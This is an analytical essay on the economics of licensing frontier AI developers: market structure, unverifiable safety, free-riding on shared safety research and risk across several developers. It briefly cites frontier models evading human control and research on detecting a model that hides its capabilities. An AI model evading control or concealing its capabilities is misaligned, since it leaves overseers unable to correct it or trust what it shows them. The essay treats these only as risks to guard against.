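# How many frontier AI developers to license when their safety cannot be verified

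## Why does it matter whether a developer's safety can be verified?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The remedies they considered included a licence to deploy such models, and perhaps one to develop them.

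A government that licenses frontier AI developers has to decide what a licence requires. It also decides how many companies will hold one, either openly, by capping the number, or as a side effect of requirements that few can meet. Economists call the number and relative sizes of firms in a market its market structure, and they have a large body of theory on how it affects the quality of what firms sell. Little of that theory concerns AI. When applied to AI safety, its conclusions differ greatly depending on whether the regulator can prove how safe a developer is. If the regulator can, the number of developers matters rather little for safety. That case is the benchmark for judging the harder one, where the regulator cannot.

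### What a licence covers

A licence here means permission to develop or release frontier models, which the state can refuse or withdraw. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, names three stages at which a state could require one: assembling a large computing cluster, training a model on it, and putting the model into use. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another before offering it to customers. A state could instead issue a single licence before development starts and attach conditions to everything that follows.

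Licensing a company means judging the organisation itself, including how it guards its systems against theft, what its staff do when a test gives an alarming result, and how it will handle models that do not exist yet. Model approval covers a single finished product, as when a medicines agency passes or rejects a drug. Only company licensing directly fixes the number of developers, because a regulator that judges models one at a time can reject most of them and still admit any company that brings a better one.

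Smith's proposed licence conditions range from secure facilities to monitoring models after release, and some are easier to enforce than others. To get a licence, a developer would have to prove that it had carried out rigorous evaluations, which an auditor can check. The developer would also have to show that a model behaves safely before deploying it, though Smith judged in January 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was "very much in its infancy".

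### Observable and verifiable

The gap between showing that a test took place and showing that a model is safe is an example of the distinction between observable and verifiable facts, which much of the economics of regulation relies on. A fact is observable if the regulator or customers can see it, whether or not they could prove it to a court. It is verifiable if they can prove it to a third party, so that a rule, contract or penalty can depend on it.

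An auditor can verify whether a developer ran a specified test before release, and what score the model got, by checking the developer's logs and running the test again. How hard the developer looked for the cause of a worrying score is at best observable. An inspector who spends a month with the safety team may become certain that it treats warnings as a formality and still lack the evidence to support a fine, because the company will produce minutes of the meetings where it discussed each warning, and judges have no standard for measuring diligence. Unverifiable safety is the part of a developer's safety that no enforceable rule can depend on. It includes what an inspector has good reason to believe but cannot prove, as well as what nobody outside the company sees. How much of AI safety is verifiable is an empirical question, and the answer is disputed.

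In most markets, customers punish some of the poor quality that courts cannot. A restaurant with bad food loses its regulars without any lawsuit. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out that this fails for goods whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. They called such qualities credence qualities, because the buyer has to take them on trust. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the organ was diseased or healthy, so she does not learn whether she needed the operation. Similarly, a motorist whose car now runs cannot tell whether the mechanic replaced one part too many.

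Protection against rare disasters also seems to be a credence quality, though Darby and Karni did not make this claim. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic failure each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance. The first has a 99.5% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, and the second has a 95.1% chance. A customer who has used both products for five years without a catastrophe has therefore learned almost nothing about which is more dangerous, even though they have learned a good deal about which writes better code.

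### How a single seller chooses quality

The benchmark assumes that buyers and the regulator can see quality and that courts can act on it. Even then, a monopolist may choose the wrong level of quality. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced this failure to prices, which don't reflect how much quality is worth to inframarginal buyers, those who would still have bought at a somewhat higher price.

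Ellison, in *Monopoly*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, gives a compact version of the argument. Buyers differ by a number $\theta$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each buys one unit or none. A buyer of type $\theta$ puts the value $v(s;\theta)$ on a unit of quality $s$, and buyers with higher $\theta$ value the product more. Producing one unit at quality $s$ costs $c(s)$. A firm that wants to sell to a share $q$ of the buyers sells to those at the top, and it has to set a price that the last of them, type $1-q$, will just accept. Its profit is therefore

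$$q\,[\,v(s;1-q)-c(s)\,].$$

Raising quality slightly lets the firm raise its price by whatever the last buyer would pay for the improvement. It stops when that amount equals the extra cost:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial s}(s;1-q)=c'(s).$$

A planner who cares about everyone would count the gain to all the buyers who get the product, and so would use the average:

$$\frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1}\frac{\partial v}{\partial s}(s;\theta)\,d\theta=c'(s).$$

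The two conditions differ only in whose valuation appears on the left-hand side. For a given number of customers, the monopolist supplies too little quality if keen buyers value it more than the marginal buyer does, and too much if they value it less. If everyone values an improvement equally, the monopolist chooses the right quality and only the price is wrong.

Consider a simple example in which quality means safety. A buyer values safety level $s$ at $\theta s$, where $\theta$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the buyers most willing to pay are also the ones who care most about safety. Serving each user costs $s^2/2$. The monopolist maximizes profit by serving a third of the buyers at safety 2/3, although the average valuation among those customers would justify 5/6. A social planner would serve two thirds of the buyers, including many who care less about safety, and for that wider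 group the right level is also 2/3. Safety is therefore the same in both cases, but the monopolist's price is twice as high. Ellison notes that two effects often work in opposite directions, because a monopolist considers only its marginal buyer when choosing quality but also serves a more demanding group of buyers.

If tastes are reversed, so that the value is $2\theta+(1-\theta)s$, enthusiasts want the product badly and care little about safety, while hesitant buyers need reassurance. The monopolist serves two thirds of the market and chooses safety 2/3 to win over the hesitant. The planner would serve everyone at safety 1/2, so the monopolist over-supplies safety. This is not a rare exception, because a company that already has the enthusiasts may well advertise and build for the worried customers it has yet to win.

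Frontier AI fits this set-up badly in one respect, because much safety work, such as testing a model or researching how to control it, is a cost per model and not per user. Suppose in the example with value $\theta s$ that the firm pays $s^2/2$ once, however many people it serves, and that serving a user costs nothing. The monopolist then serves half the market at safety 1/4, while the planner would serve all of it at 1/2. The offset disappears because a firm that restricts its sales has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of safety, so it buys less safety.

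Competition can worsen quality, leave it unchanged or push it past the efficient level, depending on the pattern of demand. *Quality and Imperfect Competition* (Gaudin 2022) extends Spence's comparison to several symmetric firms. In each firm's condition, the value of a small improvement to the marginal buyer is multiplied by a number $\varphi$, which captures how competition works in that market. For a monopolist $\varphi$ is 1, but with rivals it can be below, equal to or above 1. In one example with two firms, each firm's quality also raises what buyers will pay for the rival's product, by a fraction $\alpha$ of the amount it raises what they will pay for its own. At a given quantity, a planner or a monopolist would set quality at $(1+\alpha)/2$, but the two competitors set it at 1/2 because neither counts the benefit it gives the other. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, that is 0.7 against 0.5. Emmanuelle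 Auriol had earlier put this spillover at the centre of her own model of regulated quality.

The welfare ranking is no clearer for goods that a seller can copy for free, which is roughly true of AI models once they are trained. *Competitive Provision of Digital Goods* (2018) models firms that invest irreversibly in quality before they sell. Two firms duplicate this investment, which favours monopoly, but a monopolist has a motive to sell deliberately degraded versions, and competition can undo that, so the comparison between one firm and two is ambiguous.

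### Harm to people outside the bargain

So far everyone who gains or loses from safety is a party to the sale. The case for regulating frontier AI rests mostly on people who are not. External harm is damage that falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, such as the victims of a pathogen that somebody designed with a model's help. In the planner's condition it adds a term. If each user in the market causes expected harm $e(s)$ to outsiders, and $e$ falls as safety rises, the planner's rule becomes

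$$\frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1}\frac{\partial v}{\partial s}(s;\theta)\,d\theta-e'(s)=c'(s).$$

The monopolist's condition has no term for the external harm that extra safety prevents, $-e'(s)$, and competition does not add one. In the earlier example, value is $\theta s$ and cost is $s^2/2$ per user. Suppose there is also external harm of $(1-s)/4$ per user, which vanishes at safety 1. The planner now wants safety 1 and would serve half the buyers, while the monopolist, selling a single version, stays at 2/3. Under perfect competition, every firm sells at cost and a buyer of type $\theta$ gets the version she likes best, which has safety $\theta$. A buyer with $\theta = 0.3$ is therefore content with a cheap and rather dangerous product.

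Without any rule, market structure therefore affects outsiders, and in this example competition is worse for them. The monopolist serves a third of the market at fairly high safety and causes total external harm of about 0.03. The competitive market serves everyone, including people who want little safety, and causes 0.125. This ranking depends on the numbers chosen, so it doesn't support any particular policy. In general, no seller has a reason of its own to weigh the harm to outsiders, however many rivals it has, so liability, a tax or a rule has to supply one.

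### What a verified standard does

Suppose the regulator writes safety of at least 1 into every licence, can measure safety exactly, and can prove a shortfall in court with a penalty large enough to deter it. No firm will go below 1. No firm gains by going above it either, since at that point a further improvement costs more per user than even the most safety-minded buyer would pay. (This assumes that firms settle safety and sales at the same time, which rules out a firm first making itself safer simply to escape price competition.) Safety is now a fixed cost of 1/2 per user for everyone, and what remains is an ordinary market in which firms choose how much to sell. The standard textbook model of such a market, due to Antoine Augustin Cournot, gives these results:

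| Licensed developers | Safety | Share of buyers served | Price | Profit per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 1 | 42% | 0.58 | 0.007 |
| Very many | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

If a regulator can verify safety, the level of safety stays the same however many licences it issues, so it has no safety reason to prefer one developer to five. More licences lower the price and bring in more users, and with very many licences the market reaches the outcome a social planner would choose. The number of firms can also change how fast products improve. Economists disagree about this effect, but the regulator could leave it to the competition authorities.

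Even when a regulator can verify safety, risk can still depend on the size of the industry. If the standard leaves some risk per user, total risk rises with the number of users, and if some of the risk arises in training, each additional developer is another possible source of accidents. The regulator can address both problems by tightening the standard as the industry grows.

The standard can also affect the number of firms. Suppose proving compliance costs each developer 0.02 a year on the table's scale. Two developers can cover that, but with three, each would earn only about 0.016 before the cost, so the market settles at two without any cap. Smith similarly warns that sprawling or overbroad requirements could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. This is a drawback of licensing, but in the benchmark it harms the public through higher prices rather than lower safety.

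Spence's informational problem also remains, because verifying that a developer has met a standard does not show that the standard is a good one. To know that the right level is 1, the regulator has to know how much the average customer values safety, which prices do not reveal, and how much harm falls on outsiders, which has no market price.

### When a weak floor lowers safety

The argument above also holds only if the standard binds every firm whose choices affect the result. In AI there is usually more than one such firm, because one company trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it for medicine or law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this chain and finds that setting a minimum safety standard for the wrong company can leave the final product less safe than no regulation would.

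In the simplest version of their model, only safety matters. The regulator announces its safety floors. The general-purpose developer and the specialist then agree to split the revenue, with a share $\delta$ going to the developer. Next, the developer brings the technology to safety $b_0$ at a cost of $b_0^2$, and the specialist raises it to $b_1$ at a cost of $(b_1-b_0)^2$. The finished product earns revenue equal to $b_1$. Either company can walk away, leaving both with nothing.

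Without regulation, each company invests in safety until the cost of adding a little more equals its share of the extra revenue. The developer contributes $\delta/2$ and the specialist contributes $(1-\delta)/2$, so the product's safety level is always 0.50. If they split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and earns 0.1875.

If the regulator now requires only the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.49, a floor below what the two companies already achieve, the developer can invest nothing. With the split still equal, the specialist must either do all the work, at a cost of 0.240 against revenue of 0.245, or leave the market. It stays, for a profit of 0.005. The developer collects 0.245 for no effort, more than the 0.1875 it earned before, and final safety falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate the split once they know the floor. The developer's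 share then rises to about 88%, the specialist's profit falls to zero, and safety again ends at 0.49.

The loss can be larger than one hundredth, depending on where the floor is set. If the two companies split the revenue equally, the formulas of Laufer and colleagues imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. The range narrows as the specialist's share grows, and runs from 0.45 to 0.50 if the developer keeps only a fifth of the revenue. A floor at or above 0.50 cannot lower safety, because compliance alone then delivers at least the unregulated level. They also prove that whenever both companies get a share, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety. They solved 49,686 variants of a richer game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and found the same effect where the floor was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly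 to the specialist.

Safety floors on both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The companies could not have reached this outcome by agreement, because once the developer has invested, the specialist gains by doing less than it promised. An enforceable floor prevents that. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

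The danger lies in regulating the uses of AI lightly while leaving the underlying models unregulated. Licensing frontier developers would instead regulate the companies that build those models. In the paper's main illustration, a minimum safety standard for the general-purpose developer alone slightly raised safety in all three domains covered. The paper's model cannot show how many such developers there should be, because it contains only one. It also assumes that safer products earn more revenue and that the regulator can punish any shortfall in safety. Both assumptions are part of the benchmark, and both are doubtful for frontier AI.

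### The step that fails

The benchmark's conclusion depends on the regulator, rather than each developer, setting the level of safety. Once the law fixes that level, rivals, prices and profits no longer affect it, so the number of licences cannot affect it either.

The argument fails at that step when safety cannot be verified. A regulator can still write the figure into the licence, and an experienced inspector may know that a developer falls short of it. But a penalty that depends on something nobody can prove will not survive an appeal, and a developer that expects this will act as if the requirement did not exist. It will then choose whatever level of safety is most profitable. In Spence's model that level would stay above zero because the marginal buyer pays more for a safer product. Where safety is a credence quality, this incentive is weak, because buyers pay according to how safe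 they believe the product is and the developer gains little from spending more on actual safety. Any remaining motive has to come from the developer's own position, such as what it would lose in a disaster and how close its rivals are, and that position changes with every licence the state adds.

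## Does a second licence weaken safety that all developers share?

A second licence can weaken a developer's incentive to spend on safety research that its rival can also use. Suppose a company works out how to detect that a model is hiding what it can do, and publishes the method. If it holds the only licence, every customer who benefits is its own, and it can hope to recover the expense from them. If a second company is licensed, that company can use the method immediately for free, and some of the benefit goes to its customers instead. The second company also has a reason to spend less on its own research and wait for the next published discovery, which economists call free-riding.

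### Auriol's regulated network

Auriol (1998), in *Deregulation and Quality*, studied free-riding in an industry where a regulator chooses between one firm and two. Her model is not about AI. *Regulation of a vertically differentiated duopoly* (Sand, 2003), a later study of telephone regulation, describes Auriol's set-up. Two firms supply their products through a common network. Consumers value the network's total quality and the variety of having two firms. A firm that invests in quality cannot keep the other firm's customers from benefiting, and one customer's use of that quality leaves no less for the rest. Quality is therefore a public good of the industry.

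The regulator cannot write quality into a contract, but she controls how much each firm sells. She has to set these quantities before the firms invest, because setting them later could not affect how much the firms spend. The firms also know their production costs better than she does, which normally lets an efficient firm keep some extra profit. Sand explains that in Auriol's model this information problem stays separate from the quality problem, because the quantities she sets do not depend on how much quality the firms supply.

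In Auriol's model, the smaller producer free-rides on the larger one's investment, and the larger one then invests too little. The regulator responds by cutting the smaller producer's market share, which gives the larger, more efficient producer more reason to invest. The regulator also chooses a monopoly more often than if quality were not a concern. This does not establish a general case for monopoly, because a second firm can still be worth having for other reasons.

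Auriol finds that competition causes no welfare loss if quality is verifiable, even if the regulator can see only total quality and not each firm's contribution. This is probably because the regulator can penalise both firms whenever the total is too low, so each is liable for the whole shortfall and not just its own share. Applied to AI, this would mean that a regulator able to prove the state of the industry's shared safety would not have to trace a failing to one company.

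Sand changes two assumptions, so that the regulator can verify quality and the firms use it to distinguish their products instead of pooling it. Free-riding disappears, but the regulator still shifts production towards the more efficient firm, now because the firms hide their costs. An unequal division of the market therefore does not prove that firms are free-riding. Sand also suggests that the most important reason to admit a second firm may be that competition can later replace regulation. That reason is weaker for AI safety, because competition cannot replace the regulator when customers cannot judge safety.

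### An illustration with numbers

The following example is an illustration of the mechanism and not Auriol's own model. Suppose that an amount $S$ of shared safety brings the AI industry a benefit of $100\ln(1+S)$, for instance because customers use AI for more valuable tasks. The logarithm means that each further unit adds less than the one before. Each developer receives its market share of the benefit, and a unit of safety costs 10, whoever supplies it. A developer with market share $m$ keeps spending until

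$$m\cdot\frac{100}{1+S}=10,\qquad\text{so}\qquad S=10m-1.$$

| Market shares | Shared safety | Industry benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 9 | 140 |
| 80% and 20% | 7 | 138 |
| 50% and 50% | 4 | 121 |
| Five with 20% each | 1 | 59 |
| Ten with 10% each | 0 | 0 |

With shares of 80% and 20%, the larger developer wants a total safety level of 7. The smaller one would pay for safety only up to a total of 1. Its rival already provides much more than that, so it spends nothing and still gets a benefit of 42. The larger developer pays 70 and is left with 96, which is less per customer than the free-rider earns.

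A regulator who could set market shares would move customers to the larger developer. With shares of 90% and 10%, safety rises to 8. Whether she should create a monopoly depends on what the second developer offers apart from safety. A rival with a 20% share reduces the industry's net benefit by about 2, compared with about 19 for an equal rival, so a modest gain in variety would justify keeping the smaller one.

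An AI licensing authority would normally control only the number of developers. If it issued a second licence, customers would decide whether the market split 80–20 or 50–50, and most of the damage to safety would depend on that split. Capping each developer's computing power would give the authority control closer to what Auriol's regulator has.

A monopolist also ignores the benefits of shared safety to people outside the market. If shared safety is worth as much to them as to the industry, the best level is 19, but the monopolist still stops at 9.

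The regulator may also be able to stop free-riding without reducing the number of developers. If each licence obliges its holder to pay into a joint research fund in proportion to its sales, a developer with share $m$ pays only $10m$ for another unit of safety and receives $m\cdot100/(1+S)$. The share cancels out, so every developer would vote for a total of 9 units of safety. Payments into the fund are easier to verify than the quality of its researchers' work, so the remedy works best for things that money reliably buys, such as computing time for outside researchers.

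### When more developers do no harm

In the example, the hundredth unit of safety costs a developer as much as the first. In practice, a laboratory's own cost per unit usually rises as it does more research, because it hires the strongest candidates and tries the most promising ideas first.

Suppose instead that each unit of shared safety is worth 10 to the industry, however much there is already, and that a developer supplying $x$ units pays $x^2/2$. A developer with share $m$ then supplies $10m$ units. Because the shares add up to one, total safety is 10 for any number of developers. The total cost falls from 50 with a monopolist to 25 with two equal developers and 10 with five. Each of the five still free-rides, supplying 2 units rather than the 10 it would supply if it received the whole benefit, but together they supply as much as the monopolist. A planner directing all five would want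 10 units from each, or 50 in total, so extra licences increase the amount of safety worth having without changing the amount supplied.

The reversal comes from the cost curve. With the first example's logarithmic benefit and the squared cost, total safety is again the same for any number of developers. It stops being the same when costs rise faster or more slowly than the square. If the benefit is linear and effort $x$ costs $x^k/k$, with $k$ above 1, total safety from $n$ equal developers is proportional to

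$$n^{(k-2)/(k-1)}.$$

Four developers supply twice as much safety as one when $k=3$, but a quarter as much when $k=1.5$. Adding licences can therefore raise or lower shared safety, depending on how soon a single laboratory reaches diminishing returns.

Sand reaches a related conclusion about complete free-riding, where one firm contributes nothing to quality. In his model, both firms generally supply some quality if the regulator cannot verify it. When he treats the firms' qualities as complements, as Auriol does, complete free-riding occurs only if producing more output also makes quality cheaper to produce. That could be true of AI, because a developer with many users sees more of the ways its models fail and so may find problems more cheaply than a small rival can.

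All of this assumes that each developer's work adds to what the others have done. If five laboratories secretly run the same experiment, the industry pays five times for one result.

### Sum, best and weakest

Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that the amount of a public good doesn't always depend on the total of everyone's contributions. If each resident of a low-lying island builds a section of the sea wall, the lowest section decides whether the island floods. If several defenders fire at one incoming missile, only the best shot matters. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied this to computer systems whose reliability depends on total effort, the weakest effort or the best effort. When total or best effort counts, the party that gains most relative to its costs does the work and the others free-ride. When the weakest effort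 counts, the party that gains least relative to its costs sets the level for everyone.

As in the first illustration, the benefit is $100\ln(1+S)$ and a unit of effort costs 10, but $S$ can now be the sum of the developers' efforts, the largest effort or the smallest.

| What decides shared safety | One developer | 80% and 20% | 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Best effort | 9 | 7 | 4 |
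| Weakest effort | 9 | At most 1 | At most 4 |

The entries for the weakest effort are upper limits because no developer gains by doing more than the least careful one, and both can get stuck at a low level. In this row, cutting the smaller developer's share lowers safety. With market shares of 90% and 10%, the smaller developer has no reason to spend anything on safety, and safety falls to 0. Auriol's regulator shrinks the free-rider because the larger firm can make up for its lack of effort. That isn't possible when the weakest developer determines safety, so the regulator has to either remove the smaller developer or give it enough of the market to have a reason to spend on safety.

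### Which parts of AI safety are shared

Published research is the closest equivalent in AI to Auriol's common network. A method for testing models or interpreting their internal workings helps every developer that reads about it. Some of this research is cumulative, as when several teams each find different faults in a test. In other cases only the best effort matters, because one working method is enough for everybody. The same is true of defences that protect the public, such as a tool that finds and repairs flaws in widely used software before attackers exploit them.

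Developers probably free-ride on each other's safety research less than the arithmetic implies, for two reasons. A developer often profits from its own safety work before others can copy it, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is a better product. It can also keep a result secret, which restores its incentive to do the work but leaves other developers to go without the result or rediscover it.

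Developers also share public trust, though less completely. In 2011 German officials wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly outbreak of *E. coli*. Spanish exporters estimated their lost sales at up to €200 million a week. French growers, whom nobody had accused, reported a 75% fall in cucumber sales. An accident with one company's AI model could similarly make hospitals and banks wary of every company's models.

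*Collective Reputation and Market Structure* (Fleckinger, 2007) models how quality changes with the number of firms when buyers know the average quality on the market but cannot tell whose product is better. A shopper who knows only the region and year of a bottle of French wine is in this position. Each firm chooses how much to produce and at what quality. With $n$ equal firms, each accounts for $1/n$ of the average, so a firm that improves its product receives only $1/n$ of what buyers will pay for the improvement. As more firms enter, total output rises and quality falls.

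Safety can fall steeply as firms are added, as in the earlier example where the keenest buyers also care most about safety. The monopolist there served a third of the buyers at safety 0.67. If buyers see only average safety, Fleckinger's conditions imply that two firms serve 60% of them at safety 0.20, and five firms serve 82% at 0.04. Total welfare, counting buyers and firms but not outsiders, falls from 0.111 with one firm to 0.072 with two and 0.017 with five.

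An enforceable minimum standard changes the ranking. With a floor of 0.20, welfare is still 0.111 with one firm and 0.072 with two, but it rises to 0.079 with five and approaches 0.081 with very many. Two is the worst number because the second firm removes the monopolist's incentive for quality without adding much price competition. Fleckinger finds this U-shape in general, so the best market has either one firm or a great many. In this example, a fully competitive market does better than monopoly when the floor is above about 0.31. Fleckinger concludes that quality standards and competition complement each other. A regulator who can verify a large part of safety can therefore reasonably license more developers than one who can verify very little.

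Fleckinger notes the free-riding in Auriol's model, but he adds that its cost structure and regulatory problem are quite different from those in his own, so the two results are not repeated tests of one theory. His model also assumes that buyers know the true average quality. A monopolist does well in it because that average is the quality of its own product. When the danger is a rare catastrophe, buyers do not know the average either, and a monopolist would gain as little from unseen safety as any other firm. The result applies better to more frequent failures, such as leaked customer data or harmful medical advice.

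Sharing a reputation does not always reduce effort. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2019), in *The benefit of collective reputation*, compare two long-lived firms that sell under one brand with the same firms under separate brands. The common brand encourages free-riding in the long run, but in the short run it discourages each firm from cutting quality while relying on its good name. Which effect is stronger depends on customers' initial beliefs and the signals they receive. In Nocke and Strausz (2022), *Collective Brand Reputation*, a shared brand pools evidence from many markets, which gives a company active in all of them a stronger incentive to maintain quality, while the local firms free-ride. *The economics of collective brands* aims to show that members of a shared brand can have more reason to invest in quality than firms on their own, despite the temptation to free-ride.

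These three papers compare common brands with separate ones. They weaken the assumption that shared trust leads to carelessness, but they do not show that a second licence improves safety, because they do not examine how many firms a regulator should admit. AI developers also sell under their own names. After an accident, customers would probably avoid the company responsible more than the others, which gives each developer its own reason to be careful.

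Security mostly benefits the developer that pays for it. A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model. If one company protects its weights better, its rival's weights are no safer, so the rival cannot free-ride on that spending. The same is true of care in training, such as stopping a training run to investigate strange behaviour. A second licence therefore does not reduce the benefit a developer gets from these precautions.

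The public, however, is exposed to risks from every developer. A criminal group that wants to steal a frontier model, no matter which, will target the company with the poorest security. Better safety research at one laboratory does not help if another releases a dangerous model without applying that research. When each developer takes its own precautions, the public's safety therefore depends mainly on the weakest effort.

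### Adding up the risk of catastrophe

Suppose each developer has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that these events are independent, so that one developer's failure says nothing about another's. The probability of at least one catastrophe among $n$ developers is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each developer's annual risk $p$ is 1%, the total annual risk is 1% with one developer, 4.9% with five and 9.6% with ten. Over ten years, the total risk is 9.6% with one developer and 39% with five. This calculation assumes that no developer free-rides or cuts corners, so the risk rises with the number of developers only because there are more places where something can go wrong.

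Frontier developers' risks are probably not independent, because the companies hire one another's staff, copy one another's training methods, rent similar computers and run similar tests. A flaw that one company's tests miss may well escape the others too. The table keeps each developer's own risk at 1%, except in the last row, and varies how closely the risks are linked.

| Assumption | One developer | Five | Ten |
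|---|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw that strikes all of them together | 1% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| The whole risk comes from such a flaw | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Failures are independent, but the developers divide a fixed amount of risky activity | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Common flaws lower the chance that at least one developer fails, but they also make several failures at once more likely. They don't change the average number of catastrophes per year, which is 0.05 for five developers at 1% each. The lower chance of any failure is therefore reassuring only if the first catastrophe does most of the damage, for instance because it is irreversible. If each catastrophe adds as much damage as the first, common flaws don't reduce the expected total.

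When catastrophes are rare, the chance of at least one is close to its maximum if developers' failures are independent. If each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one cannot exceed 5% for five developers or 10% for ten, even if their failures never coincide.

A more serious problem is the assumption that a developer's risk stays at 1% when others enter. If five companies split the same customers, each may carry about a fifth of the risk from use, so the total would hardly change. The risk from training does grow with each new developer, as in the benchmark. But a monopolist could also run five projects at once, and counting licences would then understate the risk.

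Licensing more developers may also change how careful each one is. If rivalry makes them less careful, the total risk will be higher than in the first row of the table. A second licence would reduce this kind of risk only if rivalry more than halved each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe. For five independent developers to be as safe as one with a 1% risk, each must keep its own risk to about 0.2%, and for ten, about 0.1%.

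## Does a developer with fewer rivals have more to lose by cutting safety?

A developer's care over safety depends partly on what it would lose if the regulator caught it cutting safety. The only licensee in a profitable market would lose much more than one of ten licensees with thin profits. Economists call profit above what is needed to keep a firm in the market a rent. In several economic models, firms maintain quality that courts cannot enforce because they fear losing this rent. Applied to AI, those models give a regulator that cannot verify safety a reason to issue few licences. Other models give it a reason to issue more, because a threat to abandon a firm works only if there is another firm to turn to.

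### Profit as a guarantee of quality

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines when a firm will keep a promise that no court can enforce. In its model, if a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer hears of it and never trusts the firm again. Firms still cheat at the ordinary competitive price, because that price only covers their costs. They have no future profits to lose, and cheating brings a gain now. Firms maintain quality only if the price is far enough above cost that the future profits they would lose by cheating exceed the one-off gain. The paper compares this premium to "protection money" that customers pay.

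High profits normally attract new firms, which push the price down. Here the price cannot fall, because buyers would expect a cheaper firm to cheat. Newcomers instead spend the expected profits in advance on things they could not resell, such as a brand name or specialised machinery. This leaves them with only a normal overall return, but they would still lose the later income if they cheated, so the investment works like collateral.

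A developer could therefore have a lot at stake while reporting losses. Its stake is the future income it would give up by closing, minus the costs it would save and whatever it could get for its assets. It could sell its computers to another company, but a model it may no longer release is worth much less unless another licensee buys it.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium has to be. The formula is already in the working paper behind that article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980):

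$$p(q)=c(q)+r\,[\,c(q)-c(q_0)\,].$$

Here $c(q)$ is the cost of making a product of quality $q$, $q_0$ is the lowest quality a firm can legally sell, and $r$ is the interest rate over the time buyers need to find out what they bought. If a good product costs 10 to make, a bad one costs 6 and $r$ is 5%, the price has to be 10.20, a premium of 0.20 over cost. The premium rises when poor quality is hard to notice, and Shapiro gives safety features as an example. If buyers notice a cut in quality only one time in five, $r$ is divided by 0.2 and the premium rises to 1. A stricter minimum standard lowers the premium because a firm then saves less by cheating.

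### How price competition can destroy the premium

All this assumes that no firm undercuts the others. Allen (1984), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, gave a reason why none would. If a firm lowered its price, it would earn more from low quality than from high, and buyers, knowing this, would not buy from it.

Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, showed that this reasoning can fail. Suppose two firms both charge the premium price and one offers a discount for this year only. The discount doesn't change how much the firm could save by cheating on quality. It also doesn't change later prices, and the firm stays honest because of the profit it expects from later sales. Sensible buyers should therefore trust its promise of quality and take the offer. If enough of them stay, the firm gains overall and has even more to lose by cheating. Its rival can reason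 the same way, so the premium does not last, and without it neither firm has a reason to supply high quality.

The argument holds only if the discount wins enough lasting customers to make up for the lost revenue and does not make the firm's sales more erratic. The second condition matters because a firm is most tempted to cheat in an unusually good year. Kranton proves that when both conditions hold and the firms do not collude on price, no stable outcome with high quality exists.

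She suggests that industries have dealt with this by restraining competition. Medieval European guilds set quality standards and punished members who broke them. Guild rules barred German pewtersmiths, for example, from using too much lead, which buyers would discover only after long use. Guilds also limited working hours, apprentices and entry to the trade, though members had a simpler motive for limiting competition, since it kept their prices high.

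Kranton's result holds with only two firms. If a regulator capped licences at two to preserve developers' rents, the two developers could still compete those rents away by offering discounts.

### Customers who can leave

Klein and Leffler assume that disappointed customers stop buying from the firm. A monopolist's customers may have no other supplier, and in Hörner's model in *Reputation and Competition* (2002), this undermines quality. Customers see only results, which depend on luck as well as effort, and some firms never make an effort. Suppose a capable monopolist always works hard. After years of good results, its customers are sure it is capable, so they attribute the next failure to bad luck and keep paying. The monopolist then has no reason to keep working hard. Hörner takes this argument from the economist Bengt Holmström.

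Rivals change the outcome because a customer only has to decide whether another firm looks better, not whether the current one is bad. In the equilibrium Hörner studies, customers leave after a single bad result, and every surviving firm has a perfect record. This could apply to frequent, visible failures of AI products, such as wrong answers or leaked data. It does not extend to rare catastrophes, because every developer has a perfect record until the first one happens.

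Hörner and Kranton reach different conclusions mainly because buyers in their models interpret a price cut differently. In Hörner's model, the premium survives competition because buyers expect a firm that cuts its price to stop making an effort. In Kranton's, buyers see that a temporary cut leaves the firm's future profits intact, so they still expect high quality. Kranton also assumes that a firm caught supplying low quality can earn nothing from then on, however few rivals it has. Bar-Isaac (2004) points out in *Imperfect competition and commitment* that this assumption rules out any benefit from having more rivals to punish the firm.

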